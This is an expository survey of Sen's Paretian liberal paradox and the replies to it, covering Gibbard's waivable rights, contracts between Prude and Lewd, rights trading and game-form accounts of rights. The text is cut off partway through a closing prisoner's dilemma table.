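The Pareto condition is a limited form of welfarism. When everyone prefers one state to another, only those preferences count. If a sadistic pleasure should count for less when it competes with someone else's interests, we can ask why it should count fully when it helps make a preference unanimous. In the novel example, both people prefer p to l because of what each wants for the other. If we count only what each person wants to read, l is the best state.

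The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson. They argued that any method of judging policies that gives weight to something besides people's utilities must sometimes recommend a policy that makes everyone worse off. Sen's torture example shows how. Suppose we rank redistribution above torture although everyone's utility is the same in both. Now suppose each person also gets a little money in the torture state. If our ranking does not change abruptly, a small enough amount should leave torture below redistribution. But both people are now better off under torture than under redistribution, so the Pareto condition ranks torture higher.

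The proof works for any method that can rank one of two states higher when everyone is equally well off in both. Sakamoto (2024) notes in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* that it also requires the social ranking to be continuous, meaning that tiny changes don't overturn a strict ranking. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that considerations of fairness, including liberal rights, should have no weight in assessing policies.

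Chang replied in the *Yale Law Journal* that fairness can have weight without ever making everyone worse off, if we apply the Pareto condition first and use principles of fairness only when people's preferences conflict. Kaplow and Shavell had called this approach odd. Suppose that everyone is better off under law Y than under law Z, but one person gains only a penny. Law X is the same as Y except that this person is a penny worse off than under Z. Fairness would then matter in choosing between X and Z but not between Y and Z, even though X and Y differ by only two pennies.

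Chang answered that someone bears a loss for the benefit of others under X but not under Y. On his view, principles of fairness determine whose interests may give way to whose, so we need to know whether a desire is malicious before we ask anyone to sacrifice for it. When nobody makes a sacrifice, he argued, rejecting what everyone prefers would only mean telling people that they ought to want something else.

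This is a good reply to the claim that fairness and the Pareto condition are inconsistent, but it gives up continuity. Torture ranks below redistribution when everyone is equally well off, but above it once each person gets an extra penny. Someone who thought torture was seriously wrong would hardly expect two pennies to change their mind. Chang could answer that the victim also prefers the torture with the penny, which makes the case very unlike ordinary torture. How far that helps depends on whether the victim's preference is well informed and freely formed, which the Pareto condition doesn't take into account.

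Chang described two ways to build a complete ranking that puts the Pareto condition first, and they give different results for Prude and Lewd. Suppose that fairness counts only what each person wants to read, so it ranks l first, n second and p last. The first method starts from the fairest state, l, and moves p above it because both people prefer p, which leaves n at the bottom. The second method sets aside any state that everyone would give up for another, in this case l, and then picks the fairest of the rest. This puts n on top, followed by p and then l.

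Both rankings satisfy the Pareto condition and use information about fairness. But the first violates Prude's right by putting p above n, and the second violates Lewd's by putting n above l, so neither avoids Sen's theorem if rights work as he defined them. Chang rejected this definition, arguing that people should be able to waive their rights by agreement.

Kaplow and Shavell's conflict also disappears if people care enough about fairness. They counted a taste for fairness as part of a person's utility, so, as Chang pointed out, a fair policy can never be worse for everyone if at least one person always prefers it. As in Sen's result, one person with the right attitude is enough, and the impossibility depends on preference profiles that include no such person.

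### What people prefer and what is good for them

When Kaplow and Shavell call people "worse off", they assume that getting what you prefer makes you better off. But if everyone in a village prefers water from a well they don't know is poisoned, their unanimity is a poor guide to what is good for them. Kaplow and Shavell set such mistakes aside by assuming that people fully understand how each situation affects them. Even a fully informed person, though, can prefer things that have little to do with their own good, as Prude does.

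In *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, Green (2019) studied this gap using John Stuart Mill's idea that people should be free to act as long as they do not damage the interests of others. Mill distinguishes people's interests from their preferences, so disliking what your neighbour does does not by itself show that it damages you. Green gives each person a preference ranking and a separate comparison of how well different states serve their interests. A change is liberally permissible if some group of people favours it and nobody outside the group has their interests less well served as a result. A group favours a change if none of its members prefers the old state and at least one strictly prefers the new one.

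Mill's principle permits every change that the whole community favours, because no one is left outside the group, so it would permit a unanimous choice that was bad for everybody's interests. It also permits many changes that only some people favour. If what Lewd reads does not affect Prude's interests, Lewd may move society from n to l. Likewise, Prude may move it from p to n. Since both prefer p to l, they may together move it from l to p. These permitted changes form Sen's cycle. The cycle is not a contradiction in a theory of what people may do, but it means that we can't read "permissible" as "better".

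Green then asked when Mill's principle and unanimous preference would agree on every change. One of his main assumptions is that people are nonpaternalistic, meaning that if a change doesn't harm your interests and nobody else opposes it, you don't oppose it either. When only one person is outside the group that favours a change, this assumption alone makes Mill's principle imply unanimity. The change doesn't harm the outsider's interests and nobody else opposes it, so the outsider doesn't oppose it either.

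With two outsiders, each may be waiting for the other to agree. Green's example has four people, and each social state is a point on a line. Persons 1 and 3 want to move right, although moving left would serve their interests. Persons 2 and 4 want to move left, although moving right would serve theirs. A move in either direction is permissible because it serves the interests of those who oppose it, but no move has unanimous support. Each person counts as nonpaternalistic only because the other three never all agree, so the assumption never applies.

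To rule out such cases, Green also assumes that people's preferences depend only on their own and others' interests, that how they weigh some people's interests doesn't depend on how the rest are doing, and that the states vary enough for people's interests to vary independently. Under these and some technical assumptions, a change is permissible on Mill's principle exactly when nobody opposes it and somebody favours it. Green thought this would have surprised Mill, who plainly believed his principle permitted more.

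If Lewd's reading doesn't damage Prude's interests, then Prude's objection to it is paternalistic, and the theorem doesn't apply. We could instead count Prude's distress as damage. But if every dislike counts as damage, Mill's principle protects only what nobody objects to, which was Sen's complaint about Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism. Mill's principle and unanimity conflict mainly when people care about each other's lives for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

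### Nearly unanimous preferences

The proposals so far narrow the Pareto condition. It could also be widened, for example to cover cases where almost everyone prefers a change and the one remaining person has no preference. This can happen when a policy affects who will exist, since a person who is absent from one of two states may have no preference between them. The philosopher Larry Temkin showed in 1987 that a broad extension, which requires only one person in favour and nobody against, can produce a cyclic ranking with three people.

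Sakamoto asked whether a much more cautious extension would do better. His condition fixes a group of a certain size and applies only if all but one of its members strictly prefer a state and the last member doesn't prefer the other. Here is his construction for three people. Higher numbers are better for the person concerned, and a dash means that the person does not exist:

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
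|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | – |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | – | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | – | 4 | 2 |

Persons 1 and 2 are better off in A than in B, and person 3 cannot compare the two states, so A ranks above B. The same two people are better off in B than in C, so B ranks above C. Each state from A to E ranks above the next in this way, with two people in favour and one unable to compare. But persons 2 and 3 are better off in F than in A, and person 1 cannot compare the two states, so F ranks above A and completes a cycle. The same construction works for any larger group, so even support from 999 people out of 1,000 isn't enough to rule out a cycle.

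Ordinary unanimity can't produce such a cycle, because everyone would have to become worse off at each step and still end up where they started. The table avoids this contradiction because each person is absent from one state and has a 5 when they next exist. If all three people could compare every pair of states, the wider condition couldn't produce a cycle either.

Indifference causes a similar problem. Suppose two states count as equally good whenever one person cannot compare them and everyone else is indifferent. Three people each have 10 units of welfare. If we remove person 1 and then bring them back with 11, the other two are indifferent at each step, so the states before and after each step count as equally good. Doing the same with persons 2 and 3 gives everyone 11. If equal goodness carries over from one step to the next, the final state is only as good as the first, although all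 three people prefer it.

Sakamoto observes that to avoid the cycle in the table, one person's inability to compare two states must be able to block what everyone else prefers. A withheld preference must have the same power under Sen's conditional Pareto condition. If society treated a respectful neighbour as an abstainer and followed the other 999,999 people, it would be using a nearly unanimous condition of the kind Sakamoto studied. If different people withheld different preferences, society's preferences could then form cycles even if nobody had any rights.

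## Rights that conflict, are waived or are traded

Two of the three links in Prude and Lewd's cycle come from rights. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), the philosopher Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto condition and changed the rights. He first showed that rights can produce a cycle without any unanimous preference.

### One person wants to match and the other to differ

Minimal liberalism guarantees each of two people a say over a single pair of states, which is an odd way to describe a right. Suzumura (2007) argued in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* that if Ian may choose pink walls over white when everyone else has yellow walls, it makes little sense to deny him that choice when everyone else has blue ones. Gibbard therefore made each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in a feature of that person's own life.

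Suppose two people each paint their bedroom white or yellow, and nothing else varies. Write wy for the state in which person 1's walls are white and person 2's are yellow, and so on. Person 1 wants the two rooms to match, and person 2 wants them to differ:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ww | yy | yw | wy |
| Person 2 | yw | wy | ww | yy |

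If each person decides the colour of their own walls, the social ranking has to satisfy four requirements:

1. Only person 1's walls differ between ww and yw, and person 1 prefers ww, so ww ranks above yw.
2. Only person 2's walls differ between yw and yy, and person 2 prefers yw, so yw ranks above yy.
3. Only person 1's walls differ between yy and wy, and person 1 prefers yy, so yy ranks above wy.
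4. Only person 2's walls differ between wy and ww, and person 2 prefers wy, so wy ranks above ww.

Every state is now ranked below another. One case in Sen's proof also didn't use the Pareto condition, but in that case both people were decisive over the same pair of states. Here each person controls only their own bedroom, so they share no pair. Sen's conditional Pareto condition can't break the cycle, because the cycle contains no unanimous preference from which someone who respects others' rights could withhold their own.

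Suzumura described the general pattern as a critical loop, a concept he credits to Farrell. A critical loop is a chain of protected pairs that returns to its starting state and does not belong entirely to one person. In the wall example, the four states are the corners of a square and the four protected pairs are its sides. A rule can respect a system of rights at every profile if and only if the system contains no critical loop. Removing one side of the square would break the loop, for example by letting person 1 choose a colour only when person 2's walls are white. But person 1 would then, like Ian, have a right that depends on how the neighbours decorate.

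### Choices that do not depend on other people

Gibbard's second version of the rights protects your choice of white over yellow only if you prefer white whatever everyone else does. Person 1 above prefers white when person 2 has white, but yellow when person 2 has yellow. This preference is conditional, so it isn't protected. Person 2's preference is also conditional, so all four links disappear.

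With this restriction, rights alone can never produce a cycle. If they did, anyone who repainted their walls during the cycle would have to end with the colour they started with, and each repainting would have to be to a colour they prefer whatever the others do. With everyone else's walls held fixed, that person would have to prefer white to yellow and yellow to white, or have a longer circle of preferences, which a transitive ranking doesn't allow.

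The restriction leaves out many ordinary choices. You might want to go to a party only if a friend is going, or to wear a suit only if others do. Most people think these decisions are yours to make even though your preference depends on what someone else decides.

It also doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose person 1 gets 1 point from having white walls and 2 points from person 2 having white walls. Person 2 gets 1 point from having yellow walls and 2 points from person 1 having yellow walls. The points serve only to generate rankings:

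| State | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ww | 3 | 0 |
| yw | 2 | 2 |
| wy | 1 | 1 |
| yy | 0 | 3 |

Person 1 prefers white for their own walls whatever person 2 does, and person 2 likewise prefers yellow. In wy, person 1 has white walls and person 2 has yellow, so each has their favourite. In yw, each has the colour they like less. By person 2's right, wy ranks above ww, and by person 1's right, ww ranks above yw. But both people prefer yw to wy, which completes a cycle. The example has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, as does Sen's story of the novel.

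### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

Gibbard's third version of the rights starts from the observation that using a right can leave you no better off than before if other people respond by using theirs. In that case, you might prefer to waive your right.

In his example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever Angelina wants. Edwin would like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Their rankings are:

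| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin | Everyone stays single | Angelina marries Edwin | Angelina marries the judge |
| Angelina and the judge | Angelina marries Edwin | Angelina marries the judge | Everyone stays single |

Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge rather than stay single. All three prefer that Angelina marry Edwin rather than the judge. These preferences form the same cycle as in the novel example, with Edwin as Prude and Angelina as Lewd.

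Suppose you have a right over states x and y, and you prefer x. Society may then not choose y while x is available, unless your right lapses. Under Gibbard's rule, it lapses if and only if some sequence of moves starting at x reaches a state, other than y, that you like no better than y. Each move must either follow another person's right or lead to a state that everyone prefers to the previous one.

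Edwin would like to use his right to stay single instead of marrying Angelina. But Angelina could then use her right to marry the judge, and Edwin would rather marry her himself than have that happen, so his right lapses.

Angelina would like to use her right to marry the judge rather than stay single. Everyone, including Angelina, would then prefer that she marry Edwin instead. Edwin could respond by insisting on staying single, but that only returns Angelina to where she began. Such a return does not count under Gibbard's rule. Suzumura explains that this is because a person who returns to the same state still has the right to leave it, but may be stuck in a different state that is equally bad.

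Angelina's right therefore still holds, and society may not leave everyone single. The Pareto condition rules out her marrying the judge, so the only remaining outcome is that she marries Edwin. By the same reasoning, Prude's right lapses, Lewd's still holds, and Prude reads the novel.

### Why waivable rights never conflict with unanimity

Gibbard proved that some rule always satisfies both these rights and the Pareto condition. To see why, suppose that the rights that still stand and the unanimous preferences together ruled out every available state. We could then move from any state to one that rules it out, and from there to another, until the moves formed a cycle. Four steps show that there can be no such cycle:

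1. Nobody uses a right twice in the cycle. Suppose you did. Because your first right has not lapsed, you must prefer the state from which you make your second move to the state from which you made your first. The same holds for each later move, and going all the way round, you would have to prefer your first starting point to itself.
2. If you use a right once, other people's moves lead through the rest of the cycle. Because your right has not lapsed, you must prefer every other state in the cycle to the one you left, so the state you left is your worst.
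3. The move into your worst state cannot be a unanimous preference, since you don't share it. Someone else must have used a right to move there. That person's starting point is in turn their own worst state, so another right must lead into it, and so on back round the cycle. Unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle by themselves, so at least one move uses a right, which means every move does.
4. Each person has now changed their own feature once, and nobody has changed it back. The moves therefore cannot return to the state where they started.

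The rule also resolves the example of matching walls. Person 1's right to move from yw to ww lapses, because person 2 could respond by moving to wy, person 1's last choice. Person 2's right to move from ww to wy lapses too, because person 1 could respond by moving to yy, person 2's last choice. The other two rights stand and rule out wy and yy. Society may choose either ww or yw, and person 2 has white walls in both. If it chooses ww, person 2 would prefer yellow walls but has no right to them.

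### What the waiver demands

In Gibbard's system, Edwin's right lapses as a result of everyone's rankings, even if he hasn't agreed to give it up. The word "waive" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that he makes that decision.

Suzumura made a related complaint about the second wall example. Gibbard's rule selects yw, where person 1 has yellow walls and person 2 has white ones. Suzumura found this "rather hard to swallow", because each person lives with a wall colour they dislike, whatever colour the other has. He preferred wy, where the colours are reversed, which Sen's conditional Pareto condition selects if one of the two people respects the other's rights. Each person cares more about the other's walls than their own, so the complaint would be weak if they had agreed to swap colours. It is much stronger if a public rule assigns the swap without asking them.

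Applying the rule also takes a great deal of information. With ten people and two colours, there are 2^10 = 1,024 states. To find out whether your right lapses, you may need to know how each of the other nine people ranks those states, and then follow every possible sequence of responses. Even with all this information, as the economist Jerry Kelly noted, the system relies on the assumption that other people exercise their rights naively. Edwin predicts what Angelina will do on the assumption that she isn't predicting anything herself.

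Suzumura assumed instead that two people can fully predict each other, and used a theory in which each adopts a policy for responding to the other's choice. In the example where each cares more about the other's walls, the two stable outcomes are that each keeps their favourite colour or that they swap, and both people prefer the swap. But when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, no outcome is stable for both. More foresight can therefore help with Sen's paradox but not with Gibbard's first one.

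Information about preferences usually has to come from the people who hold them, and they may lie. Karni (1976) examined Gibbard's system in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, and the published version of the paper showed that people can manipulate the system by lying about their preferences. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she admits this, Edwin can safely insist on staying single, and everyone stays single. If she pretends that she would accept the judge, which Edwin would dislike, Edwin's right to stay single lapses and she gets to marry Edwin.

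Kelly proposed making rights harder to lose by having them lapse only if using them could leave you strictly worse off, since ending up in an equally good state does you no harm. Suzumura proved that this seemingly small change brings the impossibility back, even without the Pareto condition. Suppose person 1 wants the walls to match and prefers ww to yy, but is indifferent between the two mismatches. Person 2 wants the walls to differ and prefers yw to wy, but is indifferent between the two matches. Person 1 moves only from a mismatch, which is already the worst outcome for person 1, so no response can leave person 1 worse off than before. Likewise, person 2 moves only from a match and can't end up worse off. No right lapses, so the original four-step cycle returns.

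Kelly's second proposal also preserves a right when its owner could repair the damage with a further move that others cannot undo. It cancels even fewer rights, so it fails at the same profile. Suzumura tried to make the idea work by protecting only people whose preferences about their own affairs are unconditional, but found that the conflict with unanimity returned with three or more people. Gibbard's system is consistent partly because it cancels a right whenever using it might bring no gain. That may be sensible if exercising a right takes effort, but it makes the right less secure than most people would expect.

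### Whether a lapsed right still protects anyone

Sen objected that when personal rights and unanimity conflict, "the axe in the Gibbard system falls invariably on personal rights". He saw no reason why the Pareto condition should always take priority. In the novel example, a preference about what Lewd reads overrides Prude's wish not to read the book.

Gibbard can answer that both preferences belong to Prude, who ranks the second above the first. The rights that remain still protect people. You keep your right to pink walls however strongly a thousand neighbours object, provided they have no way of responding that would leave you worse off. Gibbard's liberalism is therefore very different from that of Hillinger and Lapham, which Sen criticized in 1971 for defending a person's freedom only when nobody else objects. Gibbard's rights are weakest where neighbours can do something within their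 own rights that you would hate.

Suzumura showed that a right could also lapse for the sake of justice. His rule cancels your right to x over y if the worst-off person in y is at least as well off as the worst-off person in x. This requires comparing how well off different people are, which Sen thought would do little to resolve the paradox. The comparisons help here because they determine which rights survive. Following any surviving right or unanimous preference improves the position of whoever is worst off, so a series of these choices can never lead back to where it started.

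The park example shows the drawback. Suppose that person 2 has a disability and is worse off than person 1 in every state. Person 1's right to sleep on their back lapses because person 2 is better off when person 1 sleeps on their belly. Person 2's right to pink walls stands. Together with the unanimous preferences, this leaves only state y, where person 1 sleeps on their belly, person 2's walls are white and the town has no park. Person 1 has lost the say over their own sleeping position to person 2, who will never see it. Helping the worst-off person is a good reason for a tax, but it is a strange reason to take that choice away from person 1.

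### Letting Prude and Lewd make a deal

A contract removes the need to work out whose right would lapse, because the people involved can decide for themselves. Prude could agree to read the novel if Lewd agrees to leave it alone. Both prefer this outcome (state p) to the outcome without a deal, in which Lewd reads it (state l).

Several economists concluded that free exchange dissolves the paradox. Bernholz argued in *Is a paretian liberal really impossible* that nobody would apply one decision rule, such as liberalism, in all circumstances, and that Sen's proof shows only that some situations call for a different rule. James Buchanan, in a paper he circulated in 1976 and published in 1996, objected to assigning people rights over complete social states, because once society has chosen such a state, every part of it is fixed and nothing is left for anyone to choose. If people instead have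 authority over their own actions, they can use it or bargain with it, and the outcome depends on what they do.

The deal doesn't make Sen's conditions compatible. Under minimal liberalism, Prude's preference for n over p means that society may not choose p while n is available, even if there is a signed agreement. Supporters of the contract solution therefore have to reject Sen's definition of a right, and they do. The political theorist Brian Barry held that liberalism protects a private sphere from unwanted interference but does not stop its owner from trading with it. Russell Hardin counted the rights to exchange and to make contracts among the most important that liberals recognize. According to *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a history of the debates that Sen's theorem prompted in 1971 and 1996, critics in both periods concluded that Sen's liberalism was "illiberal".

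They have a point about the definition, since a right that you cannot give up restricts you as well as your neighbours. But replacing it with a right to trade doesn't guarantee that people will make every trade that would benefit them. Gibbard's rule always satisfies the Pareto condition, but it can take away a right without its owner's consent. Contracts require consent, but they satisfy the Pareto condition only if people reach an agreement.

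A contract also cannot settle every clash of rights. In the example of matching walls, both people prefer ww to yy and yw to wy, so they could agree that person 2's walls should be white. They would still disagree about person 1's walls, because person 1 wants the two sets of walls to match and person 2 wants them to differ. To settle this by trade, they would need something else to bargain over.

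### Trading the rights themselves

Harel and Nitzan proposed in *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987) that people could exchange their rights instead of promising to act in a certain way. By Blau's test, Prude and Lewd each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves, so each would gain by trading the right to decide their own reading for the right to decide the other's.

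After the trade, Prude decides between l and n and chooses n. Lewd decides between n and p and chooses p. Society ranks p first, n second and l third, which also fits their unanimous preference for p over l.

Suzumura objected that this lets Prude decide what Lewd reads according to Prude's preferences, which he called paternalism. The word doesn't quite fit, since Lewd agreed to the trade and got something in return, as employees do when they let an employer decide how they spend their working day. Still, someone who wanted to protect private reading from other people's control might question the point of a protection that can be traded away.

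His second, technical objection is that trading rights can create a conflict where there was none. Suppose person 1 is decisive over x and y and over v and z, while person 2 is decisive over v and x and over w and z. These pairs connect the states in a line, y–x–v–z–w, so there is no critical loop. Harel and Nitzan's scheme allows the two people to swap y for z if both consider the new pairs more important. Person 1 then decides between x and z, and person 2 between w and y. But the pairs x–z, z–v and v–x now form a loop that includes rights of both people, so their rights contradict each other at some profiles.

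This problem can't be seen in the example of the novel, because swapping p for l has the same effect as exchanging the two rights whole. In other cases it is hard to say what swapping single states would mean. Suzumura's example is a good reason not to let people assemble new rights from parts of old ones, but it doesn't count against an ordinary promise by Prude to read a book.

### Sen's replies to the contract solution

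Sen's first reply was that the two might not keep the deal. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude can leave it unread, which gives n, Prude's first choice and Lewd's last. If Lewd expects this, Lewd will keep the book and read it, and the outcome is l again.

Anyone enforcing the agreement would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages. Sen thought such policing of private life was itself a threat to liberty. In the discussion of Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), one commenter noted that calling the deal a contract means that the state will enforce it, and concluded that private contracts cannot replace value judgments in the law. Unless the state enforces every agreement, including those that require it to supervise people's reading, it must decide which ones are unsuitable for enforcement.

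Sen's objection is strong for reading, sleeping and sex, but much weaker for hedges and house fronts. The three neighbours with garden gnomes all prefer no gnomes to three, so they could agree to have none. Each would then gain 3 points by putting one out anyway, but a gnome in a front garden is visible from the street, so the neighbours could enforce their agreement without entering anyone's home.

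Problems of enforcement limit what exchange can achieve, but Sen accepted that they do not show that the trade would be bad if it took place. A central planner who could reliably bring about p would still have to decide whether to do so.

Barry had asked whether the law should allow Prude and Lewd to make their contract. Sen's other reply was that the real issue was whether they would want to. If "people attach some importance to minding their own business", he wrote, the odd contract may never appear. Lewd might think that a good liberal reads what they like and lets others do the same. Barry denied that liberalism contains any principle against the deal. Both can be right, because liberalism may permit the contract without giving anyone a reason to offer it.

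In *Rights*, his rejoinder to a symposium on the paradox, Sen (1996) connected the paradox to how people form their preferences when their lives affect one another. This goes beyond whether a deal is enforceable. If Prude and Lewd become less interested in controlling each other, they may no longer have anything to trade.

### Which agreements count as voluntary

The case for letting people trade their rights rests on the principle that governments should not stop adults from voluntarily making an agreement that has no bad effects on others. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) calls this the principle of free contract and argues that it is widely accepted but ambiguous, partly because it depends on what "voluntary" means.

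Prude agrees to read an unpleasant book because Lewd will otherwise read it. This looks like an ordinary bargain if Lewd had always planned to read the book. But suppose Lewd has no interest in it and picks it up only to get Prude to offer a deal. Lewd is still acting within a right, and Prude still prefers the contract to the alternative, but the deal now resembles blackmail, and Prude would have been better off if such deals were impossible. When people can trade their rights more freely, they can also gain more by threatening to use them in ways that others hate.

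People could also make an earlier contract about which rights to have. In Dennis Mueller's *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), everyone in a community agrees on a constitution that protects certain actions. Mueller found that such rights can lead to a paradox similar to Sen's. But if the constitution's writers chose the right actions to protect, the paradox will rarely arise and will do little harm when it does. They would have reason to protect actions that usually matter a great deal to the person acting and little to anyone else, such as choosing what to read. Prude and Lewd are then an unlucky exception to a rule that both had good reason to accept. The argument is less reassuring for a community where many people care intensely about each other's religion or sex lives, because the writers may not agree to protect those choices.

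## Rights as permitted actions

When Prude and Lewd make a deal, they bargain over what each of them will do, whereas minimal liberalism concerns how society ranks two complete social states. Many critics thought Sen's real mistake was to define rights in terms of such rankings. In their view, Lewd's right to read a book is a right to pick it up and read it, and nobody needs a social ranking to know whether Lewd may do that.

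### Rights that fix features of the world

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do, whatever their goal. The alternative is to treat respect for rights as a goal, so that the best action is the one that leads to the fewest violations. If punishing an innocent person would stop a mob from violating the rights of five others, the punishment would serve this goal, but a side constraint would forbid it.

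Rights of this kind let people rule out some social states before society ranks the rest. In a passage that Suzumura quotes, Nozick wrote that "the exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world", and that society can then use a ranking to choose among any states that remain. If Nozick may live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, he rules out the states in which he lives in New York.

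In the earlier example of the bedrooms and the park, person 1's sleeping position, person 2's wall colour and the presence or absence of a park give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Person 1 sleeps on their back and person 2 paints the walls pink, which leaves two states, one with a park and one without. Both people like parks, so the town builds one. Yet both would prefer the state in which person 1 sleeps on their belly, the walls are white and there is no park. Nozick gives this unanimous preference no weight, because acting on it would mean telling person 1 how to sleep. He and Sen therefore agree that rights must sometimes override unanimous preferences, although they disagree about what a right is.

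Nozick also held that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once. This is true of the rights to choose one's own sleeping position and decorate one's own bedroom walls, but it is less clear for one group's right to march down a street and another's right to drive along it. Dowding and van Hees's *The Construction of Rights* (2003) suggests that rights are not co-possible. Rights can always be made co-possible by restricting what people may do, for example by requiring a permit for the march, but then they are co-possible because someone chose the permitted actions to make them so.

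### Game forms

A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions. It does not include people's preferences; adding them turns it into a game. The economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1985 that game forms could represent rights, and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). On their account, a right specifies which actions are permitted. You are free to take any of your permitted actions, and other people must keep to theirs. For example, Nozick may live in either state, and nobody else may force him at gunpoint to live in New York.

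The actions you are permitted to take can depend on what someone else has done. Suppose your neighbour can choose whether to invite you to a party. You are permitted to plan to stay at home either way, or to go if you are invited. You are not permitted to plan to get an invitation by threatening your neighbour with a gun. A game form can also include that plan as something you could physically do, with prison as the outcome.

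Some rights only restrict what others may do. The right not to be arrested without a warrant, for example, limits the police even if you want to be arrested. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagined a Hindu who would welcome execution for his religion because he wants to be a martyr. A government that executed him for it would satisfy his preference but violate his right. This right is hard to express through a condition that links rights to preferences, but a game form can express it by leaving execution for religion out of the government's permitted actions.

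Peter Gärdenfors had already described rights by their outcomes, without mentioning preferences, in 1981. As Peleg and Peters explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (2010), he counted a set of states as a group's right if the group is legally entitled to have the final state lie in that set. If you may choose your own shirt, you are entitled to the set of states in which it is white and to the set in which it is blue. Other people's actions determine which state in the set comes about. Deb showed in *Rights as alternative game forms* (2004) that, under a certain condition, this description captures everything about rights that a game form does.

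### Two people choosing shirts

The main example in the 1992 paper adapts Gibbard's, using shirts instead of walls. One person wants to match the other, who wants to differ. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one. In state wb, person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue, and the other states are named the same way.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
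| Person 1 | ww | bb | bw | wb |
| Person 2 | bw | wb | ww | bb |

Neither person knows what the other wants or will wear. Suppose both are cautious and pick the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. If person 1 wears white, the worst result is wb, their last choice. If they wear blue, the worst result is bw, their third choice, so they wear blue. Person 2 risks their last choice by wearing blue but only their third by wearing white, so they wear white, and the outcome is bw.

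Person 1 prefers ww to bw, and those states differ only in person 1's own shirt. If person 1 is decisive over that pair, society must not end up with bw while ww is available, so bw violates their right. But nobody interfered with person 1. They freely chose a blue shirt because they guessed wrong about what person 2 would wear, and they may regret it.

Sen requires each person to be decisive over only one pair, so we could try giving person 1 the pair bb and wb instead. But with different preferences, a free choice would violate that right in the same way. The three authors also argued that the example doesn't depend on caution, because we can adjust it to produce the same result however people choose under uncertainty. Sen claimed only that his condition must hold if a person has a right, not that it fully defines one. The example challenges that claim, because person 1 has the right and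 the condition fails.

Making the rights more generous makes matters worse. Suppose person 1 is decisive over both pairs that differ only in person 1's shirt. Person 1 prefers ww to bw and bb to wb, so society must avoid both bw and wb. Person 1 can then ensure that the two shirts match, which is more power than choosing one's own shirt gives. In Gärdenfors's terms, person 1 is entitled to the sets {ww, wb} and {bw, bb}, but not to {ww, bb}. When people speak of a right to be different, they usually mean that nobody may penalize them for trying.

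If person 2 has the same generous rights, Gibbard's cycle returns and every outcome violates somebody's right. In the game form, the cycle's four links mean that in each of the four outcomes, one person wishes they had worn the other shirt. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action, so the game has none in which each person settles on one shirt. But both people still choose a shirt, and an outcome results without anyone violating anyone's right.

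The outcome can also change when nobody's preferences do. Pattanaik and Xu pointed this out in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006), using a slightly different version of the example. If the two people above are hopeful instead of cautious, and each picks the shirt with the best possible result, both wear white. A social choice rule depends only on people's rankings and the available states, so it gives the same result in both cases.

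This happens because each person chooses only a shirt, while the state depends on both people's choices. If person 2 owned only a white shirt and person 1 knew it, person 1 would in effect choose between ww and bw, and would choose ww. Sen's condition causes no trouble here if it applies only when those are the only two states available. It causes trouble when it is extended to forbid society from ever choosing bw when ww is available, whatever else is possible. Pattanaik and Xu trace this extension to a requirement that social choices be consistent with one another. That requirement may be reasonable for a planner who picks the whole state, but there is little reason to expect outcomes to meet it when several people decide separately.

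### Motives and preferences return

Pattanaik and Xu also found problems with game forms. An employee's right to practise a religion means the employer may not fire them for practising it, but may still fire them for being lazy. Firing them is the same physical action in both cases, so a list of permitted actions has to mention motives to tell the two apart.

One solution is to list whole plans instead. Suppose an employee can choose Hinduism or Islam, and the employer then decides whether to fire them. The employer has four possible plans: fire the employee either way, keep them either way, fire only a Hindu, or fire only a Muslim. If we permit only the first two, we can state the employee's right without mentioning motives, but we still exclude the other two because of the motives they reveal.

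Preferences can also matter when we ask whether someone has violated a right. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law gives women the right to go out unescorted. A husband plans to punish his wife illegally if she does, and she stays at home. Suppose she values staying at home at 100 points and going out and being punished at 10. If she would value going out without punishment at 120, the threat keeps her at home, and Pattanaik and Xu say that he has violated her right. If she would value it at only 40, she would have stayed at home anyway, and they doubt that any court would accept her complaint.

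Both people act the same way in the two cases, so only her preferences can explain the difference. Her preferences aren't needed to determine what she is permitted to do, but they may be needed to determine whether her husband has stopped her from doing it.

### The paradox as a prisoner's dilemma

Game forms remove Gibbard's contradiction between rights but not Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity. The novel example shows this only if there are two copies of the book. Parikh noted in *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) that with only one copy, Prude's and Lewd's choices aren't independent, since at most one of them can read it.

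Suppose, as in one of Suzumura's versions, that each has a copy. Prude would most like neither of them to read it and least like both to, while Lewd would most like both to read it and least like neither to. Both would rather have only Prude read it than only Lewd. In the table, higher numbers stand for preferred outcomes, and Prude's number comes first:

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
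| Prude reads | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Prude does not read | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

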